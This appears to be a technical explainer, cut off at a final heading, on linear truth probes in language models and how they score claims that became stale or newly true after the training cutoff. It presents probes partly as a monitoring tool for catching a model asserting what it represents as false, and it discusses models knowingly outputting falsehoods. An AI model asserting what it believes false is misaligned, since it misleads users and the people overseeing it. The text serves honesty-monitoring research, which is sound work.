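# How internal truth representations in language models handle facts that changed after training

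## What is a truth direction, and what does it mean for a fact to change after training?

A truth direction is a line through a language model's internal states along which true statements tend to fall towards one end and false statements towards the other. Researchers find it by feeding a model many sentences already known to be true or false, recording the numbers the model computes for each one, and training a small classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups using only those numbers. The probe can then score new sentences. Part of the interest is practical, because if the score tracks what a model represents as true, someone running the model could compare it with the model's output and catch assertions that the model represents as false.

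Most of this research uses stable facts, such as which country a city is in, but many facts change. A model's training text ends at some date, and its weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same afterwards while governments fall and companies move. A claim can then be true throughout the training text but false in the world. What a truth probe detects in such cases depends on how researchers build the probe, when the training text ends, and how the fact changed.

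### How researchers build a truth probe

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it holds a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps, the layers. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced the now standard picture of this process. The list is a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds its own output back:

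$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is that layer's computation, which can also use the vectors of earlier tokens. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used two 32-layer models whose activations each contained 4,096 numbers.

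Building a probe starts with sentences labelled true or false. Azaria and Mitchell made most of theirs from tables. For example, they used one row of a table of chemical elements to write the true sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", then swapped in a value from another row to make the false sentence "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They added a set of scientific facts that they got from ChatGPT and checked by hand, which brought the total to 6,084 sentences on six topics. They required every statement to rest on information in the model's training text.

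The researcher then runs each sentence through the model and saves the activation at its end, because the model processes text from left to right and has processed the whole claim only by that point. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this choice in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave a model a prompt ending in a true statement that Toronto is in Canada, saved the activations, and pasted them one at a time into a run on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto". As expected, some swaps over the city's name and at the point where the model gives its answer pushed its verdict towards TRUE, but so did some over the statement's last word and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark mostly used the full stop, because activations over the last word sometimes grouped sentences by that word ("China", for instance) regardless of whether they were true.

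Finally, the researcher fits a classifier and tests it on a topic it was not trained on. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so their classifier could not succeed just by learning what true sentences about cities, for example, look like. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warns that probes trained and tested on the same or similar datasets may rely on accidental features of those datasets.

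### Three ways to find the direction

The classifier in that study was a small neural network, so it did not single out one direction the way a linear probe does. A linear probe consists of a vector $\theta$ with as many entries as the activation $x$. The probe multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The sum, written $\theta^\top x$, measures how far $x$ lies along $\theta$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ then converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, which researchers read as the probability that the statement is true. Linear probing methods differ in how they choose $\theta$.

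The simplest choice is the difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing. Average the activations of the true statements to get $\mu^+$, average those of the false ones to get $\mu^-$, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

The method first centres the activations so that their mean is zero. It assumes that the two groups differ, on average, only in truth. When the test sentences are of the same kind as the training sentences, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected version, $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group. The correction tilts the boundary to allow for features that overlap with truth.

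Logistic regression searches for the $\theta$ and offset $b$ that make the known labels $y_i$ (1 for true, 0 for false) as probable as possible:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x + b), \qquad \min_{\theta,b}\; -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\,\big]$$

Logistic regression assumes that the labels are right and that a flat boundary divides the two groups. Marks and Tegmark point out that if an unrelated feature lies along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts $\theta$ to avoid interference from that feature. It can then find a good boundary but a poor estimate of the truth direction.

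Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the answer word itself would no longer separate the pair. Then they searched for a linear probe whose probabilities for the two versions, $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$, keep this quantity small:

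$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[\,p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\,\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\,p_i^-\}^2 \Big)$$

The first term penalizes pairs whose two probabilities don't add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could satisfy that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes uncertainty. It is 0.25 for a pair at 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.0025 for a pair at 0.95 and 0.05. CCS assumes that the most prominent difference left within each pair is the model's knowledge of which version is true, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that this need not hold. Minimizing $L$ also doesn't determine which end of the line means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the more accurate one, though they also describe a way to choose without labels.

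Difference-of-means probes and logistic regression also learn from labels, and every label has a label date, the date as of which it was correct. Azaria and Mitchell took their companies from a 2022 Forbes list, so their label on "Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States" depends on how accurate that list was in 2022. CCS trains without labels, so it has none that could go out of date. If a researcher uses labelled examples to decide which end of the CCS direction is "true", a few settled facts would probably be enough.

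### The founding results

Burns and colleagues published first, in December 2022. Averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When the team put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model was 82.1% before and 83.8% after. This suggested that activations can carry information that the output does not. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported average accuracies on unseen topics of 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B, using the best layer of each. Prompting OPT-6.7B directly with a few labelled examples gave about 54%. Later that year, Marks and Tegmark argued for a linear direction. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons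 between numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy. Adding their difference-of-means direction to the activations of false statements also changed the model's output. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the best version of this intervention moved the outputs for false statements 85% of the way to those for true statements.

They also checked that plausibility was not the explanation. A model given "The city of Paris is not in" rates "France" as the most likely country to come next, which makes the sentence false, so likely text can be false in negated sentences. Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements in datasets of negated sentences.

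In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer model in which a truth direction arises because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that truth representations depend on superficial resemblance.

None of the three founding papers was designed to test claims whose truth had changed, so their implications for such claims have to be inferred. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that this leaves them unable to separate truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed". A sentence about Paris and France also gets the same label whether the property is "true now", "true when the training text was written" or "true according to most of the training text", so a probe that scores well on such sentences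 could be tracking any of them.

### Where the training text stops

The training cutoff is the latest date that a model's training text covers well. Developers usually announce one, but a single date is misleadingly precise.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated models' effective cutoff for a source, meaning the date of the version that a model fits best. The study collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well several models predicted each version. The RedPajama models best predicted the pages as they stood in mid-2019, even though their training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023, because a web crawl from one year contains many pages written years earlier, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies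 that differ slightly. Models trained on the Pile, which deliberately repeats its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, clearly best predicted the March 2020 versions. How often a version appears in the training data seems to matter a great deal, and a model can fit older versions better than a recent one if the older ones make up more of the data.

Coverage can also thin out in stages. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and looked for dates at which answer quality dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, showed drops in February 2023 and December 2024. GPT-OSS-120B showed a drop in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff of July 2024, and when asked, it gave its cutoff as September 2021. An event from the last few months before an announced cutoff may therefore be nearly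 as unfamiliar to the model as one from after it.

### Facts as functions of time

It helps to write a changeable fact as a function $h(t)$ that gives the holder of a role at time $t$. For the office of UK prime minister, the government's list of *Past Prime Ministers*, together with its pages on *The Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP*, *The Rt Hon Sir Keir Starmer KCB KC MP* and the current *Prime Minister*, supplies the recent part of the sequence:

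$$h(t) = \begin{cases} \text{Sunak} & \text{from 25 October 2022} \\ \text{Starmer} & \text{from 5 July 2024} \\ \text{Burnham} & \text{from 20 July 2026} \end{cases}$$

Let $c$ be the training cutoff and $n$ the date someone judges the claim. The four cases below use a cutoff of December 2023 and a judgement date of August 2024.

| Case | What happens to $h$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Same value throughout | The country that Paris is in |
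| Changed before the cutoff | New value before $c$, same value from $c$ to $n$ | The leader of the Labour Party, Starmer since April 2020 |
| Changed after the cutoff | $h(c)$ differs from $h(n)$ | The UK prime minister, Sunak and then Starmer |
| Wholly new | No value until after $c$ | The date of the actor Adan Canto's death, 8 January 2024 |

*EvoWiki* (2024), a benchmark of evolving knowledge, similarly classifies knowledge as stable, evolved or uncharted. Changes before the cutoff should have their own class, because the training text is likely to contain both the old answer and the new one, and the new one may appear less often. The same role can also change both before and after the cutoff. For example, Rishi Sunak replaced Liz Truss as UK prime minister in 2022, before a December 2023 cutoff, and Keir Starmer replaced Sunak after it.

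When a fact changes after the cutoff, a claim that was true in the training text becomes false, or stale, and a claim that was false there becomes newly true. Newly true claims also include those about wholly new facts, which the training text never mentioned. Stale knowledge can do harm without anyone noticing. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, whose knowledge they found to end around October 2023, about lead in the blood of factory workers. The EU had adopted a stricter limit in February 2024, but the model gave advice based on older, less protective thresholds without expressing any doubt.

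Only some sentences can become outdated. "Rishi Sunak is the UK prime minister" is true exactly when $h(t) = \text{Sunak}$ at the time $t$ when someone says it. "Rishi Sunak was the UK prime minister in May 2023" depends on $h(\text{May 2023})$, which later events cannot alter. An experimenter can use the dated sentence as a control. If a probe also scores it incorrectly, the error comes from the model's information about Sunak, not from the change of office.

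For a model whose training text ends in December 2023, the claim "Rishi Sunak is the UK prime minister" is stale as of August 2024, and "Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister" is newly true, because Starmer replaced Sunak on 5 July 2024. The example has to include the judgement date. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, so both claims are false today. A dataset that still marks the Starmer claim "true" was correct in August 2024 but is now out of date.

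Marks and Tegmark observe that models sometimes output a false statement because they do not know it is false, and sometimes apparently know it is false and output it anyway. An assertion is accurate if it matches the world, and honest if it matches what the model believes. Suppose that in August 2024 the model in the example still believes that Sunak holds the office. If it names Sunak, its answer is honest but inaccurate. Naming Starmer would be accurate but dishonest.

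## Does a truth direction follow the world or the training text?

A truth direction can't follow the world directly, because events after training don't change the model's weights. A probe on a frozen model gives the sentence "Rishi Sunak is the UK prime minister" the same score in December 2023 and August 2024, although Starmer took office in between. It is less clear what the score does reflect, because conclusions about outdated claims are mostly inferred from experiments on facts that haven't changed.

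### The fixed-weights argument

The argument has five premises:

1. A probe's score depends only on an activation and on the probe's own parameters, $\theta$ and $b$.
2. The activation depends only on the prompt and the model's weights.
3. The weights depend only on the training text, which ends at the cutoff $c$, and on chance during training.
4. The prompt contains the claim and no news from after $c$.
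5. The labels that determine $\theta$ and $b$ date from $c$ or earlier.

It follows that nothing after $c$ can affect the score $p$. In the notation of information theory,

$$I\big(p\,;\,h(n)\,\big|\,D\big) = 0$$

where $D$ stands for the training text together with the probe's labels, and $h(n)$ is the holder of the office on the judgement date. For anyone who already has $D$, the score adds no information about who holds the office now.

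The score can still be right about later events, because $D$ may support a forecast. Text from 2023 could include opinion polls and the deadline for the next election, so a model might represent a change of government as likely. The score would then reflect the forecast, and it would have been the same if the election had gone the other way.

Premise 3 fails when someone edits or retrains the weights, and premise 4 fails when a retrieved document states the new fact. Premise 5 is the easiest to violate, since a researcher only has to train the probe on up-to-date labels.

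### Training the probe on current labels

Labels from August 2024 contain news, so a probe trained on them could contain information that the model lacks. But it is hard to get that information to carry over to claims outside the probe's training set, because the probe itself stores few facts. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. On held-out statements, the probes reached AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained weights, which shows that they were relying on what the model had learned in training.

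A small calculation shows what new labels do to a difference-of-means probe. All its numbers are invented. Suppose activations have two entries, and a researcher has 100 true and 100 false statements with labels from December 2023. The true statements average $(1, 0.2)$ and the false ones $(-1, -0.2)$, so the overall mean is zero and

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^- = (2,\ 0.4)$$

Suppose also that the model places claims according to its 2023 text, with the Sunak claim at $(0.9, 0.5)$ and the Starmer claim at $(-0.7, 0.5)$. Their scores are

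$$\sigma(2 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5) = \sigma(2.0) \approx 0.88, \qquad \sigma(-2 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.5) = \sigma(-1.2) \approx 0.23$$

The researcher now updates the labels to August 2024. Five offices have changed hands, so five "true" statements become false and five "false" ones become true. For simplicity, give all five stale claims the Sunak activation and all five newly true claims the Starmer activation. The new mean of the true group is

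$$\mu^+_{\text{new}} = \frac{100\,(1, 0.2) - 5\,(0.9, 0.5) + 5\,(-0.7, 0.5)}{100} = (0.92,\ 0.2)$$

The false group's mean moves to $(-0.92, -0.2)$, which gives $\theta_{\text{new}} = (1.84, 0.4)$, a turn of about one degree. The Sunak claim now scores 0.86 and the Starmer claim 0.25, so the probe still misclassifies both, even though it was trained on them with the correct current labels.

In general, if a share $r$ of each group changes its label,

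$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - 2r\,(\mu_{\text{stale}} - \mu_{\text{newly true}})$$

With these numbers, the Sunak claim would drop below 0.5 only if about 69% of each group changed its label.

Logistic regression can do better on the claims it trains on. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and an offset can fit almost any labelling of a few thousand statements, so it could memorize that the Sunak sentence is now false. A fair test would use changed facts absent from the probe's training set. To succeed, the probe would have to use a feature that distinguishes stale claims from other claims. The model might, for instance, represent some facts as likely to change, but a probe using that feature would also give lower scores to similar claims that are still true. In experiments on a related question, probes for the correctness of a model's answers did not separate changed facts from unchanged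 ones.

If retraining a probe on current facts made it match the world, the probe would no longer show what the model believes. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares a probe to someone who forecasts share prices using tips from an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster does well by reversing every tip, but the forecasts are not the uncle's opinions. The paper borrows three conditions from Harding for calling an activation pattern a representation of truth: it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be mistaken. A direction that in August 2024 still marked as true the claim that Rishi Sunak was prime minister, a month after he left office, could meet all three. That mistaken score may be the useful one for checking the model's honesty, which depends on whether the model says what it believes.

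### The co-occurrence account

Ravfogel and colleagues' explanation of why a model would form a truth direction suggests that the direction follows the training text. In their artificial data, a subject's "true" attribute is by definition the one that usually appears with it.

Each training example has four tokens: a subject $x$, an attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and a second attribute $y'$. They might stand for the capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality and British. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A wrong first attribute is therefore a warning that the second will be unreliable too, and a model that detects the error can predict $y'$ better by being less confident in the answer it has memorized. With many possible attributes, the gain approaches

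$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is one bit per example when half the examples are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Real text seems to contain a weaker version of the pattern. In a collection of news articles, annotators marked 2.09% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as they would be if false mentions were distributed randomly across articles.

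The simplest model in the study has one layer. At each position it averages information from the tokens so far, adds the result to the residual stream and then applies layer normalization, which here divides the vector by its length. Write $g(x)$ for the attribute that the model has memorized for $x$, $e$ for a token's input code and $u$ for its output code. In a simplified form with equal coefficients, the subject and attribute together contribute

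$$\zeta(x,y) = \alpha\,\big(e_{g^{-1}(y)} - e_x\big) + \beta\,\big(u_{g(x)} - u_y\big)$$

where $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that has $y$ as its memorized attribute. If $y$ matches the memory, both brackets are zero. If it doesn't, four terms remain and the vector is longer.

Normalization turns this difference in length into a difference in direction. At the attribute's position, the vector before normalization is $e_y + p_2 + \tfrac12\zeta$, where $p_2$ is a fixed marker for the second position. With the invented values $\alpha = \beta = 2$, a matching pair gives a vector of length $\sqrt{2}$ and a mismatched pair gives one of length $\sqrt{6}$. The marker has size 1 in both, but dividing by the length makes it 0.71 for the match and 0.41 for the mismatch, which a linear probe can separate. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalization, no linear probe in this model could separate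 all the true and false pairs at that position.

They then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, using 512 subjects and $\rho = 0.99$. The model memorized the pairs within 1,000 batches, but a linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident in its memorized answer when the first pair was false. Small transformers trained on real factual sentences, paired by truth value, went through the same two phases.

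The evidence from large models supports the account only in part, and it supports the incentive to track truth better than the particular mechanism. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences before a factual prompt made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable than putting two true ones there, and adding the difference-of-means vector tended to raise its probability again. Training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B also broadly fit the account. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts the model could complete rose from 24% to 88%, and a probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.83. But the phases overlapped, and the team found no sign that layer normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal builds gradually over many layers.

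If the 2023 text leads the model to memorize Sunak as the attribute of the office, then $g(\text{UK prime minister}) = \text{Sunak}$. The account then predicts that the stale claim falls on the true side because it matches the memorized attribute, and that the Starmer claim falls on the false side because it does not. The calculation does not use the judgement date. Articles that called Sunak prime minister in 2023 were also correct at the time, so the claim would have appeared among other true statements. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test a changed fact, and their artificial data gives each subject exactly one correct attribute. The account therefore offers little basis for predicting how a model treats an office that the training text pairs with both Truss and Sunak.

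### Rival readings of the direction

For a model with a December 2023 cutoff, the main properties that a probe could be tracking predict the following scores in August 2024.

| Property tracked | Sunak claim | Starmer claim | Where it parts from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth on the judgement date | Low | High | Facts that changed after the cutoff |
| Truth according to the training text | High | Low | Facts that most people get wrong but reliable sources get right |
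| Common opinion in the training text | High | Low | Popular misconceptions |
| Plausibility as text | High | Uncertain | Negated sentences |
| What the model would say | High | Low | Prompts that lead the model to answer falsely |

The fixed-weights argument rules out the first row, except for changes that could be forecast. The other rows all predict a high score for the stale claim, so telling them apart requires testing other kinds of sentences. Marks and Tegmark's results on negated sentences already count against plain plausibility, and the CCS results under misleading prompts count against "what the model would say".

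Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that common opinion is harder to exclude. Levinstein and Herrmann attribute this to the fact that researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of. For those statements, truth also coincides with properties such as "true or asserted in textbooks" and "believed by person X". Careful selection of sentences can rule out some of these properties, but they think it can't rule out all of them.

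They also showed that the problem can arise in practice. Using LLaMA-30B, they trained probes on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts was 81% to 83% for the ordinary statements but only 37% to 41% for the negated ones, worse than guessing. Adding the ordinary versions of the test statements and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated statements to only 53% to 60%.

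Bao and colleagues attribute the failure more to the model than to the probe. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on every topic with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar, but the trend does suggest that stronger models represent truth more consistently. The test doesn't help separate truth from common opinion, because negating a statement changes both whether it is true and whether most people would agree with it.

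Probes trained without labels have a further problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss is compatible with any yes-no property of the questions. Let $h_q$ be 1 if question $q$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p^+ = h_q$ and $p^- = 1 - h_q$. Both terms of the loss then vanish:

$$\big[h_q - (1 - (1 - h_q))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h_q,\ 1 - h_q\}^2 = 0$$

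For facts that change, the property could be "the answer was yes in 2019" or "the answer was yes in 2023". A probe that tracks either one would get a perfect loss, so the CCS loss doesn't favor any date. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express either property.

In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, the most prominent feature was often not the right answer. When they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews, CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy at judging the reviews. Many CCS runs instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion. They add that the probe may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer. Logistic regression trained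 with labels worked well in all their experiments.

Some researchers expect language models to represent the beliefs of many groups, because those beliefs help to predict what the groups write. If so, a model might also represent what people believed in a given year, and an unsupervised probe could find that instead of what is true. Nobody has shown this for beliefs from a particular year.

### How far one direction carries

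To compare a stale claim with other claims, a researcher needs a direction that means the same thing for all of them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured when a direction meets this condition. They trained logistic probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their tasks ranged from statements about which country a city is in to counting problems and arithmetic. The figures here are for the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

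How well a probe generalizes to negated statements depends heavily on the layer. A probe trained on simple city statements was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated city statements was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. It can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used the last layer and two others near the end of the model.

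The directions also weakened when checking a statement took several steps. In one task, each statement gave the number of cities on a list that were in a given country. With two cities, the model could compare them directly, and a probe scored almost perfectly. Performance dropped with three. With five, a probe trained on the task reached 0.82, while one trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The longer statements were also harder by design, so length may account for part of the decline.

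Instructions changed the direction too. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a city statement and "Answer:" after it produced a direction almost at right angles to the original. The same wording also helped some probes work on other tasks. A probe trained on two-operation arithmetic had been weak on the simpler factual tasks, but with this wording it achieved an average AUROC of 0.96 on them. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence also shifted the direction, though by less, and did not bring the same improvement.

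Poulis and colleagues counted a statement as true if it matched a fixed label, and they did not test changed facts. Their results still suggest caution in using dated sentences as controls. A present-tense claim and its dated version differ in tense and length, so a gap between their scores might come from the wording. It would be better to compare them with unchanged facts written in both forms, using the same layer and instructions. The results also give reason to doubt that a probe would pick up a forecast. To represent the Sunak claim as probably out of date, a model would have to combine an office-holder, a likely election date and the date of the question, and truth directions were least reliable on multi-step tasks.

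### When the labels are out of date

All these measurements depend on labels, which go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how outdated the labels were in five popular question-answering benchmarks. They used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers can change, and searched the web in July 2025 for current answers. One benchmark, SelfAware, still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

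The last column below multiplies the first two percentages to estimate the share of the whole benchmark that is out of date.

| Benchmark and release year | Questions that can change | Outdated among those | Outdated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ, 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions, 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA, 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
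| SelfAware, 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

These are rough estimates. Human reviewers checked 105 questions and judged 89.5% of the retrieved answers accurate, so some apparent changes are probably search errors. The BoolQ figure looks especially doubtful. If 63.8% of its changeable labels were outdated, GPT-4o-mini could match both the label and the current fact on at most 36.2% of those questions. The study found that it matched the current fact but not the label on another 17.1%. The model could therefore have matched the current fact on at most 53.3%, but the study reports 77.8%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

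Outdated labels affect a probe's training and its scoring to different degrees. If the mislabelled claims have typical activations, the formula from the worked example reduces to $\theta_{\text{new}} \approx (1-2r)\,\theta$, which is a shorter vector pointing the same way, so a difference-of-means probe would hardly be affected if a few per cent of its labels were out of date. But changeable facts are not typical, since many concern office-holders, populations and records. A more flexible probe could learn to treat those topics differently. Levinstein and Herrmann also warn that wrong labels can favour a probe that tracks what is commonly believed.

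A test score depends on how current the labels are. Jiang and colleagues found that on 17% to 24% of the changeable questions, GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that the benchmark marked wrong. They tested answers rather than probes, but outdated information affects probe scores in the same way. Suppose a test has 1,000 claims, 100 of which changed after the model's cutoff, and a probe follows the training text perfectly. It scores 100% with labels from the cutoff date and 90% with current ones, although neither the model nor the probe has changed. Someone who saw only the 90% might conclude that the model represents truth poorly.

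A dataset can store two labels for each changeable claim, one for whether it was true at the training cutoff and one for whether it was true at the judgement date. If a probe follows the training text, its output should match the cutoff label wherever the two labels differ.

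## How does it score claims that became true only after training?

A claim that became true after a model's training cutoff was either false at the cutoff or could not yet be labelled true or false. If the cutoff was December 2023, a truth probe should give a low score to the claim that Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister, because it was false then. A claim about the headquarters of a company that opened in March 2024 could not have been labelled at the cutoff, so there is no clear basis for predicting its score. This is mostly inference, because the closest experiments used invented places, reworded facts and questions about recent events, and none ran a truth probe on real statements that became true after training.

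### New answers and new subjects

The Starmer claim conflicts with an answer the model already stores. Only one person can be prime minister at a time, so training text that supports Sunak counts against everyone else. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar case in which Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when the governor was Shapiro. A truth probe on that model should score "Shapiro is the governor of Pennsylvania" as false, as Ravfogel and colleagues' account also predicts.

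Some of these claims probably score lower than others. Starmer led the opposition in 2023, so the training text linked him to the job of prime minister more often than it did most people. Some relations also allow several answers. If a firm with an office in London opens another in Leeds, the model's stored information about the London office is hardly evidence against the Leeds one.

Now take an imaginary company, Tarnwick Robotics, which opened in Leeds in March 2024 and has only one office. The model stores nothing that the claim "Tarnwick Robotics is in Leeds" could contradict, unless someone later fine-tunes it on reports about the company. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, offer definitions that separate this claim from the Starmer claim. Let $K$ be what the model learned in training, $\phi$ a claim and $\neg\phi$ its negation. With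 thresholds $\zeta$ and $\xi$, the claim is

$$\begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } P(\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta \\ \text{false} & \text{if } P(\neg\phi \mid K) \ge \xi \\ \text{neither} & \text{if both probabilities are below their thresholds} \end{cases}$$

The Starmer claim is false by this definition, and claims like the Tarnwick one are meant to be "neither". But suppose the model spreads its guesses over many cities and gives Leeds 2%. The probability that Tarnwick is not in Leeds is then 98%, so with both thresholds at 90% the claim counts as false. The same would happen for every other city, although one of them must be right. For such claims to count as "neither", $P$ has to measure information about this company in particular, not just the odds, but a probe might respond to either.

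The probe might also respond to something irrelevant. In the earlier example of an invented probe $\theta = (2, 0.4)$, the first entry of the activation carries most of the information about truth. If the model has no information about Tarnwick, that entry might be 0. The claim then scores $\sigma(0.6) \approx 0.65$ if the second entry is 1.5, and 0.35 if it is $-1.5$. A two-way probe would classify the claim as true in the first case and false in the second, for reasons unrelated to where the company is. Even a score of 0.5 would be ambiguous. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, it could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is bad at separating the two groups.

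Some new facts, such as the date of Adan Canto's death in January 2024, fall in between. A model with a December 2023 cutoff may have learned from plenty of text about Canto as a living actor, which could make a probe score a claim about his death closer to "false". But this would lower the score equally for right and wrong dates, so the probe still couldn't pick out the right one.

### Three-way probes

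Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe with a separate category for claims the model has no information about. They trained it on true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The invented names stand in for content a model could not have learned.

Their method, sAwMIL, uses the activations of every token in a statement, not only the last. To build the detector for true statements, it takes three steps:

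1. It gives all the tokens in a statement one shared label, positive if the statement is true and negative otherwise. A support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, then finds a direction along which at least some tokens in the true statements stand out.
2. It relabels the tokens one by one. A token stays positive only if it scores near the top and belongs to the part of the sentence that settles the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia."
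3. It trains an ordinary support vector machine on the relabelled tokens.

The same steps produce a detector for false statements and one for "neither". After rescaling, the three detectors give scores $z_k$, which a softmax turns into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the Tarnwick claim scored $-1.0$ for true, $0.2$ for false and $1.5$ for neither (invented numbers), the probabilities would be 0.06, 0.20 and 0.74. Finally, conformal prediction uses further labelled statements to turn the scores into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set contains two labels, the classification is uncertain.

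The study tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Averaged over the models and topics, three-way probes classified statements much better than two-way probes did, and sAwMIL generalized best to topics it had not been trained on. The two-way probes could abstain, since their answer counted as "neither" unless the conformal set contained exactly one of "true" and "false". Even so, they often confidently classified invented statements as true or false. Asking the models directly was also unreliable. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct answered "false" too often, and other models also leaned towards one answer.

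The true and false directions that sAwMIL found were not opposites, which Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad take as evidence that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. Their training method could explain part of this, because each detector learns to separate one group of statements (true, false or invented) from the other two. If the three groups sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the true and false directions would be 120 degrees apart instead of 180, even though truth and falsehood were encoded symmetrically. The result is better evidence that models represent invented statements separately from true and false ones.

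Real claims that became true after training might not land in that place. "Staakess" and "Marbate" are both made up, while a claim about a new company usually joins an unfamiliar name to a familiar city. The "neither" detector may be responding partly to words that look made up. The guarantee from conformal prediction also assumes that new statements resemble the calibration statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing on text from after a model's cutoff, which would address both problems.

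### Labelling unfamiliar statements as true

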